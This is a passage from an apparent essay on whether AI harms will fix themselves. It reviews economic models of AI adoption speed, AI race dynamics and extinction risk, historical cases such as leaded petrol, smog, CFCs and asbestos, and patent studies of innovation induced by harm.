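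Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume conditions under which waiting is better. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may also lead to a disaster, after which every sector using it does serious harm. Some sectors can then switch back, but others cannot. The harm grows with the technology's abilities, because a more capable system does more damage when someone misuses it.

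Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In one numerical example, the chance starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. A planner lets the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the most dangerous last. In the example, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the harm is between one and five times the value of a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

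If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. One reason is that a permanent harm then also grows faster. The planner discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so a harm that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year forever has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the present value is 500. The other reason is that a short delay matters less when most of the benefits are far in the future.

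Faster improvement doesn't delay adoption in every sector. With the example's numbers, under the model's adoption rule, the safest sector switches after about 9 years if the technology improves quickly and 18 if it improves slowly. The most dangerous sector switches after about 59 years if improvement is quick and 43 if it is slow. The paradox also disappears for sectors where the harm is smaller than the value of what they produce, since faster improvement then calls for faster adoption. The 60-year figure is so high largely because the growth rate is so close to the discount rate that distant losses hardly shrink.

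The planner in this model controls only how widely people use the technology. The technology improves at the same rate no matter how few sectors adopt it, so the model supports a slow rollout more than slow research. Someone could accept the model and still want AI laboratories to work as fast as they can, provided most of the economy waited before using the results.

Private firms adopt a new technology too soon because they bear only part of the harm. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but the government would need to know a great deal about the harms. A single tax on all sectors would delay adoption without changing the order. A simpler policy is to bar the most dangerous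 sectors from using the technology until a set date and leave the others free.

The case for waiting also depends on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can recognize many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. But they accept that early use might teach people how to use it safely, and that faster adoption could be right if rules prevented misuse.

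### When only use teaches

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that assumption. His model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period, and if AI turns out to be harmful, it also does a larger harm d. The chance that AI is harmful is μ. If people adopt only a share of full use in the first period, their chance of noticing a real harm equals that share. Gans calls this *learning by doing* and the kind that Acemoglu and Lensman assume *lab learning*.

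Suppose first that people can withdraw AI at no cost once they know it is harmful. Let f be the weight they give to the second period compared with the first. Full use from the start is then right if

μ < (1 + f)b / (d + fb).

Without learning, the limit would be b/d. If b is 10, d is 25 and f is 0.9, learning raises the limit from 40 percent to about 56 percent. At a 50 percent chance of harm, full use loses 2.5 on average in the first period. But it also gives an even chance of finding that AI is harmless and gaining 10 in the second period, and that chance is worth 4.5 today. It can therefore be right to adopt a technology that is expected to do more harm than good at first, because learning whether it is harmful can be worth more than the early loss.

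This case is about as favourable to early release as possible. In the earlier ethical example, release had to raise the chance of a fix by more than 1/7, whereas here full use raises the chance of discovering a real harm from zero to certainty, and nothing is lost by stopping.

If people can't withdraw AI, the answer depends more on how dangerous they think it is. The table applies Gans's assumptions to the same invented numbers and gives the best level of use in the first period, as a share of full use.

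| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Use teaches, withdrawal possible | Use teaches, withdrawal impossible | Lab finds 80% of real harms, withdrawal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 0% |
| 42% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When people can learn about AI's harms only by using it, and nobody can withdraw it, optimists should hold back a little and mild pessimists should use some AI in order to learn. If laboratory testing is good enough, neither group has a reason to start early. In the first row, waiting is best if testing would find more than about 62 percent of real harms.

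Much therefore depends on which harms a laboratory can find. Gans notes that testing before sale works well for drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. For example, students may stop making an effort because AI can do their assignments, or a new social media algorithm may have harmless effects at first and wider ones later.

Gans's model often understates the value of small trials, because it assumes that a trial with 5 percent of users has only a 5 percent chance of detecting a real harm. If a product injures one user in a hundred, a trial with a few thousand people will almost certainly reveal the harm. The assumption is more realistic for harms that appear only when most people use a technology.

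Gans also finds that preparing for harm can weaken the case for learning through fast adoption. Better cyber-security or support for people who lose their jobs would lower d, so discovering a harm early would prevent less damage. If d falls from 25 to 15 in the example with withdrawal, the limit without learning rises from 40 to 67 percent, and the limit with learning rises from 56 to 79 percent. Learning then adds 12.5 points instead of 16. Someone who expects people to cope well with AI's harms therefore has a stronger argument for using AI, but a weaker one for adopting it quickly in order to learn.

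### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Learning from use does not protect against extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. His models include neither learning nor later safeguards, so he comes close to applying the present-mitigation standard to the worst possible harm.

In the first model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off. He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because the gain of 10 percent is ten times the risk of 1 percent.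 As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to their consumption, so at some point they should stop running AI.

The best time to stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they should run AI for 40 years, by which time consumption will have risen 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57 percent gain in consumption and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, they should stop once a year of life is worth five years' consumption. It is already worth six years' consumption, so they shouldn't start at all.

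Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they would accept more risk. When γ is 2 and the risk of extinction is 2 percent a year, Jones's formulas imply that someone who consumes half as much as the average American should want to run AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent, while the average American should not want to run it at all. Since extinction would kill both, they can't each choose their own level of risk.

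In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, and AI may also save lives. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The model assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| What AI provides if people survive | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
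| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk, because its benefit is limited. Halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years, is worth a far larger risk. Giving more weight to future generations doesn't necessarily make people more cautious, since those generations would live longer too. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and very little discounting, the highest acceptable risk is about 3 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives and about 91 percent if it does.

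These figures are the strongest support from any of the models for the argument that delay causes deaths. But they treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and they would accept less risk. The figures also compare using AI with never using it. Jones mentions that research might make AI safer and that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. A later forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause to his model. After its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025, a pause turned out to be best in some cases.

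### Firms that race although they expect to lose

Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Jones all work out what a single careful planner would do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn instead study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

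When there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), a university article about the research, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that four firms have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, and there is a 20 percent chance that AGI causes a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300 and nobody wins the prize. A firm that races can expect 20 − 60, or −40. If it drops out and the other three carry on, it can expect −60. It therefore keeps racing, although all four would be better off if none of them raced. A firm with no rivals could expect 80 − 60, or +20.

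*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because it appears in every competitor's calculation and cancels out. In the example, racing is better than dropping out by 20 however large the loss is, but only if dropping out leaves the danger unchanged. If one firm's departure cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to below about 13 percent, that firm would do better to leave.

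Bueno de Mesquita and her or his colleagues' policy results follow from the firms' incentives.

Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when few firms compete, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when many do. A firm that can commit to a slower, safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious public project can have the same effect. In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to cut corners. However, reducing the number of firms concentrates the power that Buterin wants to keep dispersed, a drawback the model does not include.

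Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could slow an AI race and reduce its risk. The starting point is again the AI Futures Project's 18-month race, which has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If three laboratories had to follow the same rule on how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable, the pace that served their own joint interests would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. Making every laboratory spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would lower that chance only to about 54 percent.

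Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one firm can achieve alone, because its rivals only partly slow down. These numbers depend on an untested scenario, but they show why a laboratory might sincerely want a slower race and still not slow down.

### Why the recommendations differ

| Model | Does use produce the remedy? | Can people undo the harm? | Who decides? | What follows |
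|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | No, people learn as time passes | Only in some sectors | A planner, compared with private firms | Adopt gradually, with the most dangerous uses last |
| Gans | Use reveals the harm, and the remedy is to stop | Yes in one version, no in the other | A planner | Adopt sooner if people can withdraw AI |
| Jones | No | No | A planner | Accept a small risk, or a large one if AI greatly lengthens lives |
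| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No, firms must pay for safety in advance | No | Competing firms | Have fewer firms, binding commitments or a cautious public project |

Changing one assumption in these models often changes the recommendation. If every sector in Acemoglu and Lensman's model could switch back after a disaster, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one. If laboratory tests replaced learning by doing in Gans's model, pessimists would have no reason to adopt early. A planner's advice to go slowly, even if sound, won't slow firms that are racing one another.

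The right assumptions also differ from one AI harm to another. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its users may reveal the fault and the company can change the chatbot, but neither version of learning helps much with published weights or a permanent loss of control. It is therefore hard to use any of these models to defend a single speed for all of AI.

Even Gans's model, the most favourable to learning through early use, supports only part of the self-remedy claim. In the model, people learn by using AI that it is harmful, and then they give it up. Accelerationists expect people to keep the technology and make it safe, which requires someone to invent a safeguard and bring it into general use.

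## Historical cases: how long remedies took and who produced them

In the economic models, much depends on who bears a harm, who can stop it and how soon people discover it. These conditions varied widely across six past harms: crashes of the first jet airliner, electrical fires, smog from cars, lead in petrol, damage to the ozone layer, and asbestos. For each, we can date the first credible report of the harm, the demonstration that a remedy worked, the first serious requirement to use it, and its general use.

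Nielsen's theory is that companies provide safety well when customers suffer from a fault at once and can see what caused it, and badly when the harm takes years to appear or falls on other people. In an earlier essay, he called the quick correction of visible faults a "safety loop", and described clean air laws and treaties as ways of closing the loop when customers can't. He based this theory partly on the same six cases, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. But their details still show where the theory needs changing.

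### Airliners

The Comet, built by the British firm de Havilland, began carrying passengers in May 1952. Between May 1953 and April 1954, three Comets broke up in the air, killing all 99 people on board. After the second breakup, in January 1954, the airline BOAC stopped flying Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause. Flights resumed in March, and the third Comet broke up 16 days later.

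Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. Government engineers put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as a series of flights would, until the metal failed. An official inquiry blamed metal fatigue for the January crash and concluded that it had probably caused the April one. De Havilland strengthened the cabin, and a redesigned Comet entered service in October 1958. Nielsen notes that sales never recovered, but other manufacturers learned from the crashes. He estimates that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in the past 50 years.

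Airliners fit Nielsen's theory better than any other case, because a crash kills customers immediately and everyone hears about it. Even so, the market didn't correct the Comet by itself. The airline put it back into service too early, and the government grounded it and found the fault.

Nielsen sees the billions of dollars that Boeing lost over its 737 MAX as a sign that the system works. But airlines kept flying the aircraft for more than four months after the first crash, in October 2018. Regulators around the world grounded it only after a second crash brought the deaths to 346.

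Customers can also resist safety measures. The deputy head of safety at a major airline told Nielsen that backward-facing seats would be very slightly safer, but that airlines won't install them because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as a sign of strong market demand for safety in aviation. But it also shows that a market supplies only as much safety as customers will put up with, as carmakers found with the ignition interlock.

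### Electrical fires and the insurers

On May 5, 1881, the New York Post's *Fire from Electric Wires* reported an accident that had alarmed insurers. The next day Thomas Edison assured the city's fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year, according to O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. In October the New York Board of Fire Underwriters (1881) adopted a short set of rules on the capacity, insulation and spacing of wires.

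The fires continued, and around 1890 insurers noticed heavy losses in the better class of building, where they had felt safest. Some suspected arson before they traced the problem to electricity. Nobody seems to have counted the deaths, but an insurance journal counted 121 electrical fires in 1890, with losses of $1.2 million, and 750 in 1900, with losses of $6.4 million. These figures were far too low, since the insurers' electrical bureau listed 2,650 fires in the year to April 1900.

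William Merrill, a young electrical inspector, proposed that insurers test electrical products before the public could buy them. His employer, the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, turned him down. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories, attributes the insurers' change of mind to the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The fair had miles of new wiring close to walls of jute and plaster, and insurers considered refusing to cover it. They agreed to insure the fair after they brought in Merrill to inspect the wiring.

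Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station with money from insurers and some electrical manufacturers, and issued its first test report in March 1894. The laboratory later became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. In 1895 its small staff ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

Customers probably couldn't have brought about this remedy. If bad wiring burns down one house in 500 each year, most householders will never have such a fire, and those who do may not know the cause. An insurer covering 100,000 houses pays for 200 fires a year and can look for a pattern. It can also refuse to insure a building with unapproved wiring. Nielsen's theory therefore needs a small change. Whoever sees the cost doesn't have to be the customer, but must have some power over what people buy or sell.

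The law helped too. Electrical, insurance and architectural associations worked together on the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* (1897), which 125 city governments were enforcing by April 1901. UL introduced a label for approved products in 1906. Crawford reports that buyers would pay more for labeled products, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for testing. UL separated financially from the insurers in 1917 and relied on fees from manufacturers, who paid whether or not their products passed. About half of the products failed at first. By 1923, UL was issuing 50 million labels a month.

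The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Electrical Malfunction Fire Trends* estimates that electrical faults still caused 23,700 fires in American homes in 2023, killing 305 people. Deaths had fallen by 19 percent over ten years, but the number of fires had risen by 2 percent.

### Smog

Los Angeles had its first recognized smog attacks in the summer of 1943. People could see only three blocks ahead and had burning eyes and nausea. According to the California Air Resources Board's *History*, residents blamed a chemical plant, but the smog continued after the plant shut down. It also continued after a county agency set up in 1947 regulated power stations and oil refineries. CalEPA (2021), the state's environmental agency, says the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit identified cars as the main source in 1952. He found that sunlight was turning their exhaust into smog.

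Eugene Houdry, an engineer known for improving oil refining, demonstrated a partial remedy in 1954. Crawford describes the device as a small box of coated ceramic rods that turned unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Houdry had a basic version for cars by the late 1950s, but it wasn't ready for sale. Leaded petrol ruined the catalyst, and nobody had tested the device in extreme heat or cold.

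Carmakers had little reason to solve these problems, because even a driver who hated smog would have gained almost nothing by buying a converter. Suppose 4 million people each drive a car whose exhaust does $200 of harm a year, spread evenly among them, and a device costing $100 a year would prevent it. If everyone fits the device, each person pays $100 and avoids $200 of harm, but someone who fits it alone pays $100 and avoids only a two-hundredth of a cent of harm.

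In a 1969 lawsuit, the US Justice Department alleged that the carmakers had conspired to delay pollution controls since as early as 1953. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports the allegation that they agreed to wait a year before fitting a device that cost buyers only $5 to $10. The government also alleged that executives had said exhaust controls were impossible for 1966 models, then supplied them because outside companies had developed similar devices. The two sides settled *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* that year, so no court ruled on the allegations.

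The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut pollutants by 90 percent by 1975. Time wrote in 1973 that Congress had tried to "legislate into being technology that did not exist". Ford warned that it might have to stop making cars, but the industry began serious work on Houdry's catalytic converter, with help from the glassmaker Corning and the metals company Engelhard. Carmakers won a one-year extension of the federal deadline, which Congress later moved to 1981. California got permission to set its own standards, which were strict enough to require catalysts on 1975 models. The law professor Ann Carlson tells the story in Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

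Converters became standard on new American cars in 1975, and a version that also removed nitrogen oxides followed in 1981. By then, Crawford reports, emissions of nitrogen oxides were 76 percent below 1960s levels, and emissions of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel were 96 percent below. Carlson says that converters have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Even 200,000 lives over 50 years would be 4,000 a year, so each decade without converters may have led to tens of thousands of deaths, though fewer cars were on the road in the 1950s.

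Catalytic converters became standard 32 years after the first smog attacks. Scientists took nine years to find the main cause. It took another 18 to pass a law strict enough to make a catalyst necessary, but only five more for companies to put one in most new cars. Some of those 18 years may have been unavoidable, since engineers might not have been able to meet a strict law in 1955. But the speed of the work after 1970 suggests that much of the delay was due to a lack of pressure.

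Congress had also required safety tests for drugs before scientists had good methods for doing them. It passed the law in 1938, a year after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans. Crawford describes how government scientists then spent two decades working out how many animals to test, for how long and at what doses, before publishing guidelines in 1959. In both cases the law came before the remedy and gave people a reason to develop it.

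### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors and its subsidiaries began promoting a lead additive for petrol that prevented knock, the noise an engine makes when its fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Workers who handled the additive soon fell ill. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of research, describes a group of poisonings at a New Jersey refinery in which 80 percent of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Production stopped, federal officials held a hearing in May 1925, and production resumed.

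*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from a month before the hearing, in which the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government realized what was happening. This is the kind of harm that Nielsen expects markets to miss. The danger to refinery workers was obvious and at least interrupted production, but a child breathing exhaust fumes had no symptom that a parent could trace to leaded petrol.

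A remedy for leaded petrol already existed. Motorists had driven on unleaded petrol before the 1920s, and General Motors' own researchers knew that ethanol also prevented knock. But almost half a century passed before the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit lead on health grounds, in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that Hanson, the official who wrote the proposal, had trouble finding scientists who would publicly support it, because few published studies backed it. The EPA argued that the law allowed it to protect people without irrefutable evidence of harm.

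Smog provided another reason to remove lead from petrol. Lead ruined the catalytic converters meant to reduce smog, so the EPA ordered petrol stations to stock unleaded fuel in time for the 1975 models. Lead levels in the air began to fall almost at once, according to Carlson, and in Los Angeles they were 50 times higher in the 1970s than they are today.

Other countries took much longer. Kannampilly (2021), in *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, reports that the United States, China and India had given up leaded petrol by 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, used up its supplies in July 2021. The UN agency estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. At that rate, a month's delay in ending its use worldwide would mean about 100,000 early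 deaths. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* ranks leaded petrol as by far the most serious of history's three great episodes of lead exposure, ahead of lead in Roman food and in early modern drinks.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the lead additive at General Motors, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. CFCs weren't flammable, or poisonous in normal use, so manufacturers switched to them. Nielsen counts this as a success for the market. But the gases slowly rose into the upper atmosphere and destroyed ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Refrigerator owners couldn't have noticed this and had nothing to gain by replacing their refrigerators.

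In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the damage was still largely a prediction. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their CFC use, but later amendments ended almost all production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere.

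The response was far quicker than the one to lead, although the harm was just as hard for customers to see. One reason was that Du Pont, the largest producer, had something else to sell. Nielsen explains that the company had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and, after some hesitation, supported the change. Other manufacturers then followed. If the substitutes had belonged to a rival, Du Pont might have fought the treaty.

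Nielsen also argues that people respond better when they expect a threat to be worse. The case of the ozone layer supports this, but the case of leaded petrol doesn't, unless the claim only covers warnings that convince a large part of the public. Henderson called lead in petrol probably the greatest public health question Americans had ever faced, but companies sold leaded petrol for another half century.

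The harm CFCs did between 1974 and the end of production is hard to estimate because no one can trace a particular skin cancer to them. The harm is also continuing, and scientists don't expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state until around 2040 over most of the world and the 2060s over Antarctica. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

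### Asbestos

UL's first test report was on asbestos paper. Merrill found that it was fireproof, as its maker claimed, but that it absorbed moisture and was no good as electrical insulation. UL's authorized history acknowledges that UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It also says asbestos saved many lives by preventing fires, but gives no figure.

A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1930 a British government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers doctors examined, and rules on dust in some factories followed in 1931. The rules did little to protect the builders who cut asbestos boards or the people who later removed them. By 1960, researchers had linked asbestos to two kinds of cancer. In 1999 Britain banned the last type still in use there, and the United States did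 the same in 2024. Several large countries still use asbestos, which kills an estimated 200,000 or more people a year worldwide.

The disease often appears decades after a person breathes in the dust, so the market did badly, as Nielsen's theory predicts. The role of insurers is more surprising. Fire insurers paid for burned buildings and not for damaged lungs, so the people who had made wiring safer had good financial reasons to recommend asbestos. Life insurers noticed the danger, and by 1918 American and Canadian companies generally refused to cover asbestos workers, which protected the companies but not the workers.

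Fire insurers couldn't easily avoid electricity, because it was spreading into most of the buildings they wanted to insure. Someone who bears the cost of a harm therefore has a reason to pay for a remedy only if avoiding the technology would cost more than the remedy.

### How long the remedies took

| Harm | First credible report | Remedy shown to work | Remedy required | Remedy in general use | Years from report to general use |
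|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal fatigue in the Comet | 1954 | 1954–58 | 1954 | 1958 | 4 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1970s for sprays, about 1990 for refrigerators | 1987 | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | 22–36 |
| Electrical fires, United States | 1881 | From 1894 | By 1901 in 125 cities | By 1923 | About 40 |
| Smog from cars, United States | 1943 | 1954 as a prototype, early 1970s for cars | 1970, for 1975 models | Mid-1980s, as old cars wore out | About 40 |
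| Leaded petrol | 1924 | Before the 1920s | 1970s in the United States | About 2000 for most people, 2021 for all road use | 76–97 |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1930s for dust control and some substitutes | 1931 in some British factories, 1999 for a full British ban | Not yet worldwide | 128 so far |

Some of these dates are debatable. Doctors warned about exhaust fumes in 1923, but nobody knew that cars caused smog until 1952, so the remedy for smog could have taken about 60 years or about 30, depending on the starting date. The Comet row covers a single fault in one aircraft from one manufacturer, which is much easier to correct than a fuel on sale in every country.

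The differences are still large enough to matter. Suppose someone had judged each technology in the year of the first credible report, looking 50 years ahead. Even if they had known that a remedy would come, under the expected-mitigation standard's formula they could have counted 92 percent of its benefit for the Comet, 56 percent for CFCs in rich countries, about 20 percent for wiring or smog, and none for leaded petrol or asbestos. The formula assumes that each remedy arrives all at once, so it leaves out earlier partial improvements.

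Engineers and scientists, many of them in private companies, developed most of the technical remedies. The cases differ more in who gave them a reason to: passengers and regulators for aircraft, insurers and cities for wiring, legislators for cars, and governments acting together for CFCs. With lead and asbestos, nobody with enough power gave them a reason for decades, even though alternatives existed.

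### The limits of famous cases

These six harms are not a fair sample, because writers remember them for being serious and for having a cause that someone eventually found. Makers of toys and toasters often correct a fault before many people have heard of it, so famous cases probably make remedies look slower than they usually are. But no list can include harms that nobody has recognized. In 1950 a historian of technology would have left out the damage from CFCs, and much of the damage from leaded petrol, while both were happening.

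All six cases also come from societies that stayed rich and stable enough to study a problem and act on it, so the sample leaves out any society that a technology ruined. The harms in these cases killed or injured many people but left the rest able to respond.

Nobody can rerun history without a particular law or campaign, either. Perhaps carmakers would have adopted the catalytic converter by 1985 without the Clean Air Act, as customers became richer and cared more about the air. For CFCs, scientists have simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, and in one simulation two-thirds of the ozone layer is gone by 2065. But that simulation assumes CFC production would have kept growing, and some companies and countries might have cut it anyway.

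Leaded petrol remained in use about 25 years longer in Algeria than in the United States, although drivers in both countries used similar fuel and the same remedy was available to both. A remedy known to work therefore doesn't spread by itself. The comparison is too rough to establish how much of the gap was due to laws, since Algeria was also poorer and had to pay for changes to its refineries.

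### Two readings of the record

An accelerationist can point out that people have greatly reduced five of the six harms and reduced asbestos use in many countries, while keeping electricity, cars, refrigerators and air travel. If people in 1881 had refused electric light until it was safe, they would have kept using candles, oil lamps and gas, which also started fires. Crawford notes that electrical and electronic products now cause fewer fires than arson does. Some dangers were also hard to discover without wide use, since a few hundred cars would not have covered Los Angeles in smog.

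Crawford also thinks people have become better at acting early. When scientists learned to combine genes from different organisms in the 1970s, some of them called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments. In 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to agree on safety rules before any known accident had forced them to. This example supports caution as much as speed, because the scientists paused until they had safeguards.

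Critics of acceleration see decades of avoidable harm in the same record. They can point to lead, where people had the remedy and a clear warning by 1925, and to the 18 years between Haagen-Smit's discovery and the Clean Air Act. People shortened these delays by refusing to wait. Officials proposed a limit on lead before they had many studies, for example, and Californians kept to the 1975 deadline when the federal government gave way. Companies often opposed them. If they had assumed that the market would deal with these problems, the problems would probably have lasted longer.

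Both readings are right about part of the record, but the accelerationist one assumes that each product had to be accepted or refused whole. Cars were worth having despite their exhaust, and electricity despite the fires. It doesn't follow that leaded petrol was worth having, because people could have had cars without it. The same goes for CFCs in spray cans, and for asbestos wherever another material would have resisted fire well enough. Refusing those products in 1925 or 1975 would have meant somewhat more expensive fuel, a different spray can or different insulation, but people would still have had the technologies that made the twentieth century richer.

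## Statistical studies: whether harm leads to invention

A few famous cases can't show how often harm leads to a remedy. Economists have used much larger data sets to study whether people invent more protection when a danger or a cost rises. If the self-remedy claim is right, more harm should lead to more work on remedies, this work should put more remedies into use, and the harm should then fall. Most studies test only the first step.

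These studies build on the theory of *induced innovation*, or invention in response to a price, a law or a loss. John Hicks, who later helped devise the compensation test, proposed an early form of the theory in 1932. He argued that when something firms need becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

Researchers usually measure invention by counting patents. A patent application shows what an invention is for, where the inventor lives and when they applied, so researchers can compare Japan's patents for earthquake-proof buildings before and after the Kobe earthquake of 1995. But the count leaves out inventions that firms keep secret and mitigations that nobody can patent, such as building codes and insurance rules. Patents are also weak evidence that an invention works well or that anyone uses it. A patent for the seat belt, for example, would have shown little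 more than that someone had worked out the idea in detail.

### When fuel becomes expensive

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) studies American energy patents from 1970 to 1994, which includes the oil crises of the 1970s. Popp's 1999 draft describes 22 groups of technologies, half for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for using less of it. Popp measured each group's patents as a share of all patents, so that a general change in how readily people file patents would not distort the result. He also counted how often later patents cited earlier ones to estimate how much useful knowledge inventors could build on.

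High energy prices and useful existing knowledge led to more energy patents. In the published article, a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually raises these patents' share by about 3.5 percent. At that rate, a lasting doubling of prices would raise their share by about 28 percent.

The response was quick but didn't last. In most of the groups, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. In the draft, Popp attributes this to diminishing returns from research, as inventors used up the more promising ideas. He also suspects that some of the early patents were for ideas that already existed but weren't worth selling until energy became expensive.

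Invention is also only part of how people respond when prices rise. In *The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001), Popp estimated that new inventions produced a third of the change in industrial energy use that followed a price change, and that the other two-thirds came from firms replacing energy with other things they could already buy.

These results support Julian Simon's argument about scarce materials, but they are weaker evidence that harm leads people to invent remedies. Oil became expensive in 1973 because exporting countries restricted supply, not because burning it had become more harmful.

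Fuel taxes make drivers pay for some of the damage that burning fuel does. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tracks car-industry patents in 80 countries over several decades, counting those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. When firms faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, they produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

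However, firms also tended to keep inventing what they and other firms had invented before. Suppose a carmaker files 90 patents a year for combustion engines and 10 for electric motors. If a fuel tax cuts its combustion patents by a tenth and raises its electric ones by a tenth, the carmaker will still file 81 dirty patents and only 11 clean ones. This is a problem for the argument for spreading a technology quickly and letting the remedy follow, because its makers meanwhile get better at producing the harmful version. The same habit becomes an advantage once a firm has enough experience with the clean version.

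### After earthquakes, floods and droughts

Natural disasters allow a more direct test because the harm itself varies. In *Necessity as the mother of invention*, Miao and Popp (2014) compared disasters with later patents for technologies that protect people from them. Their 2013 working paper covers up to 30 countries over about 25 years. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. Because good protection makes a disaster less deadly, they also checked some results using physical measures, such as an earthquake's magnitude, instead of the damage it did.

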